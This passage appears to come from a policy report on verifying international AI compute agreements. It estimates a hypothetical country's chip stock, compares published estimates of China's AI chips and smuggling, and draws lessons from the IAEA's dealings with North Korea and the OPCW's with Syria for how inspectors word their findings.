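| Hidden site | Power while running | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
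|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | about 1.5 MW | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 14–16 MW | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 H100e | 140–160 MW | 3 hours | 4 months |

To exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, the operators of a hidden site with 10,000 H100e would have to keep it powered, cooled and secret for more than three years. To exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴, they could leave the chips in boxes for years and then run them for little more than a day. Monthly electricity bills would barely show such a short run, so inspectors would need hourly or daily readings and a reason to look at that site. An agreement with a low limit therefore depends much more on finding stored chips.

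A large power load alone doesn't show that a site is a hidden data center. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Inspectors would have to look inside such sites to know what is using the power. A site with 100,000 H100e would need about twice the average mine's capacity, which is one reason it would be harder to hide.

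**Maintenance.** If 5% of a site's chips fail each year, a site with 10,000 would need 500 replacements annually. If the operators order them from the vendor, the serial numbers of the faulty chips may reveal that the machines are in the wrong country. If they use no replacements, the site shrinks to about 8,100 working chips after four years.

The risk of a leak also grows over time. If each person who knows about the chips has a 1% chance of reporting them each year, as in the whistleblower example, a store known to 20 people has an 18% chance of being reported in the first year and a 63% chance over five years. For a running site known to 100 people, the chance is 63% in the first year and more than 99% over five. Nobody has measured the 1%, but a small store that stays switched off is much easier to keep secret than a large site in use.

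### Country X's last nine months

Talks on Country X's agreement opened on 1 April, nine months before the reference date of 31 December. Inspectors now go back to the 20,000 H100e that owners had written off without proof. According to the registers, owners wrote off 6,000 of these in the three years before talks opened and 14,000 in the nine months after, about nine times the earlier monthly rate.

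Part of that increase is to be expected. If Country X's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, growth alone would raise write-offs a little more than fourfold, to roughly 7,000 H100e in those nine months. The inspectors therefore start with the owners responsible for the other 7,000. If every unproven write-off were false, the expected stock would rise from 1,060,000 to 1,080,000 H100e and the discrepancy from 60,000 to 80,000. The inspectors leave both figures unchanged until they have checked the write-offs.

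The confirmed disposals include 15,000 H100e that owners sent abroad after talks opened. Foreign customs records show that 10,000 of these went to subsidiaries of Country X's companies, in a country outside the agreement. The declared total correctly excludes them because it covers only chips on Country X's territory. But the companies can still use them, so the inspectors ask Country X to add them to its schedule of chips abroad and to give notice before any are brought back.

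## When independent estimates disagree

Inspectors now have separate estimates of Country X's foreign purchases, domestic production, smuggling and disposals. Before combining the estimates, they need to know how wrong each could be and whether the errors are related. China is a useful test case, because several groups have published totals for its AI chips, and the largest is two and a half times the smallest.

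### Totals for China

| Estimate | What it counts | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, from supply | Chips in China plus chips rented abroad | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | Chips needed for China's AI workloads | 2.8 million | 1.9–5.6 million |
| Official statistics, end of 2025 | "Intelligent computing" capacity | about 1.6 million | none given |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled ones | 1.12 million | not shown here |

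The supply count adds about 460,000 H100e bought legally abroad, 452,000 smuggled, 904,000 made by Chinese companies and 1,026,000 rented in other countries.

The demand estimate, by a different writer, starts from the amount of computing work to be done. ChinaTalk estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation algorithms, surveillance and similar uses would keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. It assumes the chips serving them are busy 55% of the time, so these uses need about 431,000. Training needs another 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000. ChinaTalk then assumes only 20% of the fleet is working at any moment, because many chips are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives a total fleet of 2.8 million.

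The official figure, 1,590,000 PFLOPS of AI computing at the end of 2025, comes from a government speech cited in a reader's comment under the supply article. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second, but chips can perform far more low-precision operations a second than high-precision ones, so the total is hard to interpret without knowing the precision. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese news report on the National Data Administration's annual review, specifies 16-bit operations. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion of those a second, so the total is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100e.

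CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), an English account of the same review from a Chinese trade-promotion body, gives the total without the numerical precision. An H100 performs about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so a reader who assumed 32-bit precision would get 24 million H100e, more than Epoch's count for the whole world.

That mistake would be easy to make, because an older definition published by the Beijing municipal government measures data-center computing power in 32-bit operations. Older totals may also be in 32-bit operations. The Fujian provincial government (2025) cites a ministry figure of 90 EFLOPS of AI computing at the end of 2024 (an EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS). If that figure were in 16-bit operations, it would equal 91,000 H100e, fewer than the 116,000 H800s alone that ChinaTalk estimates China had bought legally by then.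 The ministry probably used a different unit, so comparing its figure with the later ones would show growth that never happened.

### Why the totals differ

**Location and access.** Chips rented abroad make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's supply total. The largest uncertainty among them is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, linked to ByteDance and Oracle. Under a rule based on territory, like Country X's, those chips belong in Malaysia's declaration. Without rented chips, ChinaTalk's count falls to 1.8 million. Epoch's estimate of 1.12 million excludes rented and smuggled chips, and adding its separate estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e also gives about 1.8 million.

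Estimates can disagree because they use different units. H20s make up about three-quarters of the chips in ChinaTalk's count of legal purchases but less than half of their computing power. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, although ChinaTalk says it is arguably better than an H100 at serving requests. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* counts cards instead, and reports that Chinese makers delivered 1.65 million AI processors and that AMD's 160,000 were 4% of the market. That implies a market of about 4 million cards, with about 2.2 million from Nvidia. The Nvidia figure is higher than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the Nvidia chips China has bought legally since 2020, so the market count probably includes weaker cards that ChinaTalk leaves out.

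**Cut-off dates.** The official total keeps growing. The table's conversion to H100e assumes that every figure uses 16-bit operations, as the first one does.

| Date | EFLOPS | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 or 2,400 | 2.2 or 2.4 million |
| End of September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

The March figure is from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and the September figure is from 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. Estimates for December and March could therefore differ by 18% and both be right.

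China also has two official figures for its intelligent computing capacity at the end of June. The industry ministry's is 2,185 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), while the head of a state data institute gave 2,400, according to the trade outlet Internet Info Agency (2026). The difference equals more than 200,000 H100e, over three times Country X's discrepancy, and could have arisen without anyone hiding chips.

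Private estimates don't show which is closer. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026. The growth rate in the title implies about 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, 14% below the official figure. By September the official count had already passed their forecast for the whole year.

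**Failed chips.** ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have burned out. If 5% of the chips in China had failed, subtracting them would lower its count for China by about 90,000 H100e. A larger share of smuggled chips may be lost, because Nvidia won't service them and ChinaTalk is unsure how well other engineers can.

### Estimates of smuggling

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. In its model, shell companies buy small lots from resellers, while front companies run real cloud businesses abroad and send on part of what they buy. The researchers also found 132 online listings for restricted chips in China. Those listings imply a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers call this data patchy and probably unreliable.

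Epoch AI later compared CNAS's and ChinaTalk's results with its own. The table follows that comparison but adds the 2024 figure ChinaTalk used.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | CNAS's estimate | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000, from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
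| H100e, 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100e, both years | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ partly because they are based on different mixes of smuggled chips. In CNAS's model, about a third of the 2024 chips are A100s, which are worth about 0.3 H100e each. ChinaTalk used CNAS's chip count but treated every chip as a full H100e, so the same chips total 103,000 H100e in CNAS's estimate and 140,000 in ChinaTalk's. For 2025, Epoch's chip count is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its H100e total is 54% higher because Epoch thinks about half the chips were Blackwells.

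A single court case can also change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before US prosecutors announced the Super Micro case. ChinaTalk then raised the lower bound on smuggling in its model, which increased the median by 30% to 312,000. The alleged shipments took place in 2024 and 2025, so the increase reflected new evidence rather than new chips reaching China.

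Epoch's diversion estimate is even more sensitive to new cases, because it divides known smuggling by a guessed detection rate. In the rough version of Epoch's calculation in the section on smuggled chips, the Super Micro case accounts for 106,000 of the 192,000 H100e in known cases. Without that case, and with the detection rate still at 25%, the estimated total would fall from about 610,000 to about 275,000. But a big discovery is evidence that investigators are finding more of the smuggling. If the true total was 610,000 all along, the discovery raised the detection rate from 11% to 25% and should not have changed the estimate.

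If investigators found another 10,000 H100e smuggled into Country X, the known amount would rise from 30,000 to 40,000. With the detection rate fixed at 25%, the estimated total would rise from 120,000 to 160,000. With the total fixed at 120,000, the detection rate would rise to 33%. The right response is probably somewhere in between. Inspectors should decide how much to adjust the total and the detection rate before the next case arrives, or each indictment will automatically push their estimate up.

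### Why agreement can mislead

ChinaTalk's two writers did not compare their estimates until they had finished, and they took the match at 2.8 million as a sign that they might be on the right track. The writer who estimated demand adds that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

The match is weaker than it looks because the estimate depends on how much of the time the chips are assumed to be working. A fleet working 30% of the time would imply 1.9 million H100e, and one working 10% of the time would imply 5.6 million. ChinaTalk says a change of one percentage point moves the estimate by about 186,000, but that is the average over this range. Going from 10% to 11% would lower it by about 500,000.

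The last step also seems to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 chips it divides by 20% include serving chips that are idle 45% of the time and training chips that are idle eight months of the year. The number in use at any moment is closer to 237,000 serving chips plus an average of 34,000 training chips. Dividing that total of 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published result.

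Official data can't settle the right utilization percentage. Xinhua also reports a utilization rate of 71.4% for computing facilities nationwide, which would put the fleet below 800,000 H100e if it measured how busy the chips are. But it may instead measure the share of racks in use, which is the Beijing definition of data-center utilization.

The two totals may not cover the same chips. The supply count reaches 2.8 million only by including chips rented abroad, while the final step of the demand estimate is about chips China has bought.

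ChinaTalk and Epoch also agree closely on the chips inside China, at 1.82 million and 1.78 million H100e. But much of ChinaTalk's count comes from the estimates it would be checked against. Its figures for legal imports and Huawei's chips use Epoch's data, and its 2024 smuggling figure comes from CNAS. Those inputs account for about 1.3 million of the 1.82 million, or 72%. If Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output is wrong, both totals will be off by the same amount and will still agree.

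The rest of the match is partly luck, because two differences nearly cancel. ChinaTalk has about 240,000 H100e more than Epoch in legal and domestic chips, partly because it counts nine Chinese makers besides Huawei, with about 204,000 H100e between them. Epoch's sales estimates leave out most of these. Epoch has about 210,000 H100e more in smuggled chips. An inspector who saw only the totals would conclude that both groups had found the same stock, when they disagree about where more than 200,000 H100e came from.

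The smuggling estimates share evidence too. Epoch's resale model follows CNAS's. ChinaTalk and Epoch both use the Super Micro case and the Financial Times' report of $1 billion in smuggled chips. If that figure is too high, correcting it would lower both estimates.

The official total depends less on the other estimates, and it exceeds the sum of legal purchases and domestic production by about 240,000 H100e on ChinaTalk's figures and 490,000 on Epoch's. Country X's declared total also exceeds what those two sources can explain. China's statisticians may have counted smuggled chips without asking where operators got them, or included weaker processors that the two groups leave out. A total alone can't show which explanation is right, but a list of chip models and serial numbers could.

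### Combining Country X's evidence

Inspectors in Country X can now put their own figures together:

*850,000 from vendors + 150,000 made at home + 120,000 smuggled − 60,000 disposed of = 1,060,000 H100e*

The simplest way to get a range is to assume that the errors in all four estimates push the total in the same direction. The lowest total would be 800,000 + 120,000 + 50,000 − 80,000 = 890,000, and the highest would be 900,000 + 180,000 + 300,000 − 40,000 = 1,340,000. This range is very cautious, because reaching either end would require all four errors to occur together.

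ChinaTalk's supply range appears to rest on the same assumption. The low ends of its four parts add up to 1.75 million H100e and the high ends to 4.8 million, almost exactly the range it gives with 90% confidence. If the errors in the four parts were independent, the 90% range would be narrower.

Independent errors partly cancel, so statisticians combine them by squaring each one, adding the squares and taking the square root. Country X's four estimates could be too high by 50,000, 30,000 and 70,000 for the three sources of chips, while disposals could be 20,000 higher than estimated. In thousands, the combined downward error is:

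*√(50² + 30² + 70² + 20²) ≈ 93*

Upward, the smuggling error is 180,000 instead of 70,000, and the combined error is:

*√(50² + 30² + 180² + 20²) ≈ 190*

The expected stock is therefore roughly 970,000 to 1,250,000 H100e. The method is approximate for ranges as lopsided as the one for smuggling, and a full simulation would probably put the middle somewhat above 1,060,000. The same method would narrow ChinaTalk's range for China to roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

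Country X's range includes both the declared 1,000,000 H100e and a true stock of 1,250,000 H100e. If the higher figure is correct, the declaration omits 250,000 H100e, a fifth of the country's stock.

Treating the errors as independent is a judgment, and it would be a bad one if the government were hiding chips. The same officials could protect smugglers, alter the factory's logs and approve false write-offs, all of which would raise the true stock above the estimate. If those three errors rose together and only the vendors' error stayed independent, the top of the range would be about 1,300,000. Inspectors should use the narrower range only if they have reason to think that nobody hiding chips controls the factory logs or disposal records.

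### Where better evidence helps most

Most of the width of the independent-error range comes from uncertainty about smuggling. The table shows how the range would change if inspectors learned one figure exactly and it matched their central estimate.

| Figure known exactly | Expected stock | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 970,000–1,250,000 | 280,000 |
| Disposals | 970,000–1,250,000 | 280,000 |
| Domestic production | 970,000–1,250,000 | 280,000 |
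| Vendors' deliveries | 980,000–1,240,000 | 260,000 |
| Smuggling | 1,000,000–1,120,000 | 120,000 |

The next inspectors and the next request for records should focus on the smuggled total. Settling it would narrow the range by more than half, compared with about 7% for months spent perfecting the vendors' ledgers.

The most practical first step is to measure Country X's detection rate from serial numbers instead of using Epoch's 25%. Inspectors could sample the roughly 60,000 declared H100e that neither the foreign vendors nor the domestic maker supplied. If 50 of 200 such chips, each from a different purchase, matched known smuggling cases, the rate would be 25%, with a 90% range of about 20% to 30%. The 30,000 H100e in known cases would then imply that between 100,000 and 150,000 were smuggled, and the expected stock would be about 1,000,000 to 1,130,000. The declaration would be at the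 bottom of that range, with at most about 130,000 H100e missing.

If only 25 chips matched, the detection rate would be 12.5% and the central estimate of smuggling would double to 240,000. The range for the expected stock would then start at about 1,100,000, and the declaration would fall outside it.

Even if the declared and hidden chips came from the same smugglers, both results depend on the sampled chips having been bought separately. If the 200 chips came from 25 eight-chip servers, the chips in each server would probably all match or all fail to match, and the 25% figure would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. The smuggling range would then be roughly 80,000 to 270,000 H100e, not much narrower than the inspectors' existing range.

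## From a discrepancy to a finding

Country X's declaration is 60,000 H100e below the inspectors' central estimate but still inside their range. More evidence may narrow that range, but eventually the inspectorate has to raise the mismatch with the government and then report a conclusion. The parties should agree on the steps and deadlines before any state is under suspicion, because a state will contest any rule that seems written for its case.

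| Step | Time allowed | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck the inspectorate's own figures | 1 month | The range keeps widening until the discrepancy fits inside it |
| Ask the state for an explanation and records | 5 days for a reply, 2 months for records | New explanations arrive without documents |
| Visit | 24 hours for one site, 3 months for a group | Inspectors get into the building but not the part they asked about |
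| Accept an amended declaration | By the next 90-day update | Amendments cover only what inspectors have already found |
| Refer the matter to the governments | 1 month for a last chance to comply | The governments ask for more talks and set no deadline |

The limits of 5 days, 24 hours and 90 days come from the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the final month roughly matches the time the IAEA's Board once gave North Korea. The other times are rough judgments. In total, the steps would take about ten months.

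Someone who did not make the original estimate should repeat it. Inspectors may be tempted to skip this first step because they trust an estimate that took them months. Epoch AI once had to remove about 1 million H100e from its world total after a subtraction error, and Country X's whole discrepancy is 6% of that amount.

Inspectors should start by asking the state broad questions. If they ask whether Site 17 has undeclared chips in its third hall, the operator can admit to those chips and disclose nothing else. If they ask for a list of the equipment in every hall, the operator has to decide what to disclose without knowing what the inspectors suspect.

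If the answers don't settle the matter, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends a focused investigation, with more interviews and more frequent random checks at the suspect organization. Such an investigation is expensive and unpleasant for the state, which also gives the state a reason to keep its records in order. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the state switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This would do little about hidden chips, since the state would switch off only the clusters it had declared.

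### North Korea, 1992 and 1993

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. On 4 May it sent the IAEA an initial report that listed a small quantity of plutonium. It said it had separated this plutonium from used reactor fuel in one operation in 1990.

Separating plutonium leaves radioactive waste, and the isotopes in both depend on the history of the fuel. Inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the declared waste, and by July they had found that the two did not match. In a briefing to the UN Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Hans Blix compared them to two gloves that don't match. There had to be undeclared plutonium that matched the waste, and waste the inspectors had not been shown that matched the plutonium. Inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the missing plutonium amounted to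 grams or kilograms.

The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) gives the dates of what followed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1992 | Inspectors notice the inconsistencies |
| September | North Korea allows brief visits to two suspected waste sites |
| 30 November–1 December | The two sides hold talks in Vienna |
| January 1993 | Senior IAEA officials, and then an inspection team, visit North Korea |
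| 9 February | The IAEA formally requests a special inspection of two sites |
| 25 February | The IAEA's Board calls access "essential and urgent" and asks for a report within a month |
| 12 March | North Korea announces that it will leave the treaty |
| 1 April | The Board finds North Korea in non-compliance |

One of the sites visited in September had nothing to do with nuclear work. At the other, officials saw what looked like a one-storey building holding military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower floor, which landscaping had since hidden. Other pictures showed workers burying what looked like a second waste site and planting trees on it. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but that each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Waste was therefore the better thing to look for.

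The IAEA first asked for another informal visit, which it thought North Korea would find easier to accept. It had never used a special inspection to enter an undeclared site. North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using information from another country. The IAEA replied that its doubts came from its own samples, so it could not ignore the other country's pictures, and it offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets.

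The Board found that North Korea had broken its agreement by denying access, and that the IAEA was "not able to verify" that no material had been diverted to weapons. It did not accuse North Korea of hiding plutonium. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation. Inspectors could then report a state for denying them access to a site without having to prove what was inside.

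The finding came about nine months after the first inconsistencies, but it did not produce the missing evidence. The UN Security Council (1993) adopted a resolution on 11 May. By September, North Korea's atomic energy minister was calling the nuclear question "a political issue" in letters circulated by the United Nations. In May 1994 North Korea was unloading fuel rods that inspectors needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted Blix's warning that the chance to secure them would be gone "within days". The IAEA reported that year that nothing had changed on the inconsistencies, and in November 2002 its Board was still calling on North Korea to comply.

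### Syria, 2013 to 2026

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a chemical attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It submitted its initial declaration on 24 October, according to B2's *First step in Syria's plan to dismantle chemical weapons* (2013). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had listed.

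Inspectors had much more trouble with what Syria had not listed. From 2014 the OPCW raised 26 issues about gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration. Syria amended it repeatedly, but the OPCW's 152nd monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), lists only seven issues as resolved. The OPCW concluded that the declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete".

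In July 2020, almost seven years after Syria's declaration, the OPCW's Executive Council gave the country 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. No single event like North Korea's refusal had forced a decision. Syria completed none of the required measures, and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights in the organization.

The real change came after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, when the new authorities handed over boxes of documents and let inspectors interview former weapons experts. By May 2026 the OPCW had information on more than 100 possible sites beyond the 26 that Syria had declared, and had visited over 20 of them. That month its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. According to UN News' *Syria*, some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

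In June Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to its declaration. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that Syria's foreign minister called this the country's own initiative, though it came after the inspectors' discovery. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria has since destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. The search is not finished, and in early November an OPCW team found what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

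Syria got its rights back before anyone could call its declaration complete. The original condition was that it finish all the measures set in 2020, and in late May 2026 the OPCW reported that it had finished none. But the member states had already allowed the Executive Council to take progress into account, and the Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*). This was probably sensible, since the new government was helping inspectors. The inspectorate should still only report the facts and leave rewards and penalties to governments. If the OPCW's finding had decided whether Syria got its rights back, a wish to reward Syria could have put pressure on the OPCW to call the declaration complete.

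The Syrian case is a reason to be cautious about amended declarations. An amendment is encouraging if it contains something inspectors didn't know, but one that only repeats what they have just found shows that the state is tracking their findings. An AI agreement could require automatic referral after, say, the third amendment that adds only chips inspectors had already found. Without such a limit, a state could draw out the process for years while still answering every question.

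A state that comes forward voluntarily deserves gentler treatment. In 1992 Romania's new government told the IAEA that its predecessor had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium in 1985. The IAEA's Board still sent the case to the Security Council, but only for information.

### Choosing the words

The inspectorate's wording matters because governments will decide whether to trust the agreement partly on the basis of one or two sentences.

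| Wording | What it commits the inspectorate to | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Complete" | Nothing is missing anywhere in the country | One undeclared store above the reporting threshold |
| "No evidence of incompleteness" | Inspectors found nothing missing where they looked | Evidence of an omission that they already had |
| "Consistent with the evidence within a stated range" | The declared total and the inspectors' own estimate, with its limits, are compatible | An error in the estimate, or a true stock outside the range |
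| "Unable to conclude" | The evidence doesn't support a judgment either way | Enough evidence for a judgment, which inspectors overlooked |

No inspectorate could know enough about holdings as small as 16 H100e to call a declaration "complete." "No evidence of incompleteness" is much weaker than it sounds, because an inspectorate that had inspected nothing could truthfully report it. The IAEA's 1992 statement on South Africa took this form, six months before the world learned that the declared uranium had come from bombs. For Country X the phrase would now be false, since inspectors have found undeclared chips at Site 17.

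A finding of "consistent with the evidence" is useful only if it comes with the range, from which readers can work out the largest omission that the evidence allows. A wide enough range makes any declaration consistent, so the inspectorate should always state that largest omission next to the finding. In 1992 the IAEA called South Africa's declared uranium "consistent" with the plants' records but gave no figure for how much could be missing.

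"Unable to conclude" can be the right verdict, and the OPCW's refusal to vouch for Syria's declaration turned out to be justified. But the verdict can apply both to a state that refuses access and to an honest one whose companies threw away their invoices, so inspectors should say why they couldn't reach a conclusion. The IAEA did this with North Korea by naming the information and the two sites it had asked to see.

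Cooperation can justify accepting some gaps. In the PNNL conversations, Demetrius recalled of South Africa that "the more transparency we have, the more we can accept". This is reasonable if the openness extends to places the state did not choose. Syria let inspectors confirm the destruction of every production facility it had declared, while hiding others.

### False accusation and false assurance

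An inspectorate can make two serious mistakes. If it wrongly accuses a state, as governments wrongly accused Iraq before the 2003 war, that state may leave the agreement, and others will have less reason to admit inspectors. If it wrongly reassures the other parties, they will go on limiting their own computing while a rival trains models in secret.

How sure inspectors should be before making an accusation depends on the relative costs. If *p* is the probability that the state is hiding chips, an accusation is worth making when

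*p > A ÷ (A + S)*

where *A* is the cost of a false accusation and *S* the cost of a false assurance. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a false assurance is four times as bad, it falls to 20%, and if a false accusation is three times as bad, it rises to 75%.

The harm a false assurance could do depends on what the agreement forbids. The largest omission that Country X's range allows is 245,000 H100e, counting the correction at Site 17. Scher and colleagues estimate that this much computing power could reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than an hour and one of 10²⁷ in about seven weeks. Inspectors have no special knowledge of how much harm reaching either limit would do. They should publish the range and their reasons, and let the governments that would bear the harm choose the threshold. However, inspectors can report a refusal of access as a breach without estimating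 *p*.

### What the visit to Site 17 changes

Country X declared 20,000 H100e at Site 17, but the computers there drew 12 MW more than those chips should need. The inspectors recheck their allowance for cooling, ask the operator for its equipment list, and then visit. They find ordinary servers drawing 7 MW and a hall with 5,000 undeclared H100e drawing the other 5 MW. Country X corrects its declared total to 1,005,000. The expected stock already allowed for such chips, so it stays at 1,060,000, and the discrepancy falls to 55,000.

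Inspectors then have to judge whether the omission was deliberate. Suppose that before the visit they thought there was a 30% chance that the government was deliberately leaving chips out. The best evidence is whether the serial numbers of the chips they found appear in the vendors' ledgers. If the government were hiding chips, the inspectors would expect the numbers to be missing 80% of the time. If it were honest, they would expect this 20% of the time, in cases where a company had bought smuggled chips without the government's knowledge. Finding the numbers missing would therefore raise the probability of deliberate omission from 30% to 63%, while finding them listed would lower it to about 10%.

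The ledgers list all 5,000 chips as ordinary deliveries to a tenant at Site 17. The tenant thought the operator would declare them, and the operator thought the tenant would. The building would also have been a poor place to hide chips, because it was metered and inspectors were certain to visit. The penalty-free period for Site 17 ended when inspectors first asked about the site, so the correction comes too late to avoid a penalty, but a small one would be enough.

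The visit should still lower confidence in the other large sites' figures. Without the ordinary servers, Site 17 would have drawn 25 MW, which 20,000 H100s can use under heavy load, so the meter readings alone might not have prompted a visit. The same misunderstanding could exist at other sites with tenants. If the figures for each of the other 39 sites omitted 5,000 H100e, the true total would be 1,200,000, still within the inspectors' range.

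However, inspectors went to Site 17 because it looked the most suspicious, so the declaration is probably more accurate for a typical site. They can check this by counting the chips in every hall at 10 of the other 39 sites, chosen at random. If nine or more of the 39 had a similar omission, there would be less than a 5% chance that the 10 visits missed all of them. Finding none would therefore limit this kind of error to about eight sites, or 40,000 H100e. Since inspectors could visit all 39 sites within months, they should start with these 10 and then visit the rest.

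### A draft finding

With those counts still to come, the inspectorate could report the following:

> 1. Country X declared 1,000,000 H100e as of 31 December. Inspectors found a further 5,000 at Site 17, and Country X has corrected its total to 1,005,000. The evidence indicates that the omission resulted from a misunderstanding between the site's operator and a tenant.
> 2. The inspectorate estimates from other evidence that Country X held between 970,000 and 1,250,000 H100e, which is consistent with the corrected total.
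> 3. The inspectorate cannot exclude an omission of up to about 245,000 H100e. Most of this uncertainty concerns smuggled chips. The estimated range assumes that factory logs and disposal records are genuine.
> 4. The inspectorate has not found that Country X is deliberately hiding chips. Country X has given inspectors access to every place they asked to visit.
> 5. Three matters remain open: the origin of about 65,000 declared H100e that known suppliers do not account for, 20,000 H100e that owners wrote off without proof, and the chip counts at the other 39 large sites.
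> 6. The inspectorate will issue a revised finding within six months. If Country X refuses records or access needed to settle these matters, the inspectorate will report the refusal as a breach.

The figure of 65,000 in the fifth paragraph is 5,000 higher than the earlier estimate. The chips at Site 17 came from known vendors, so another 5,000 chips on the original list must have come from somewhere else.

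Country X's government will probably object to the third paragraph, because newspapers will print "245,000" without the rest of the sentence. Its rivals will object to the second, because they want a firmer verdict than "consistent". The inspectorate could satisfy either side by dropping a number, but readers could not then tell this finding from one based on far weaker evidence. The deadline in the last paragraph matters as much as the wording, since Syria's open issues had no deadline for almost seven years.
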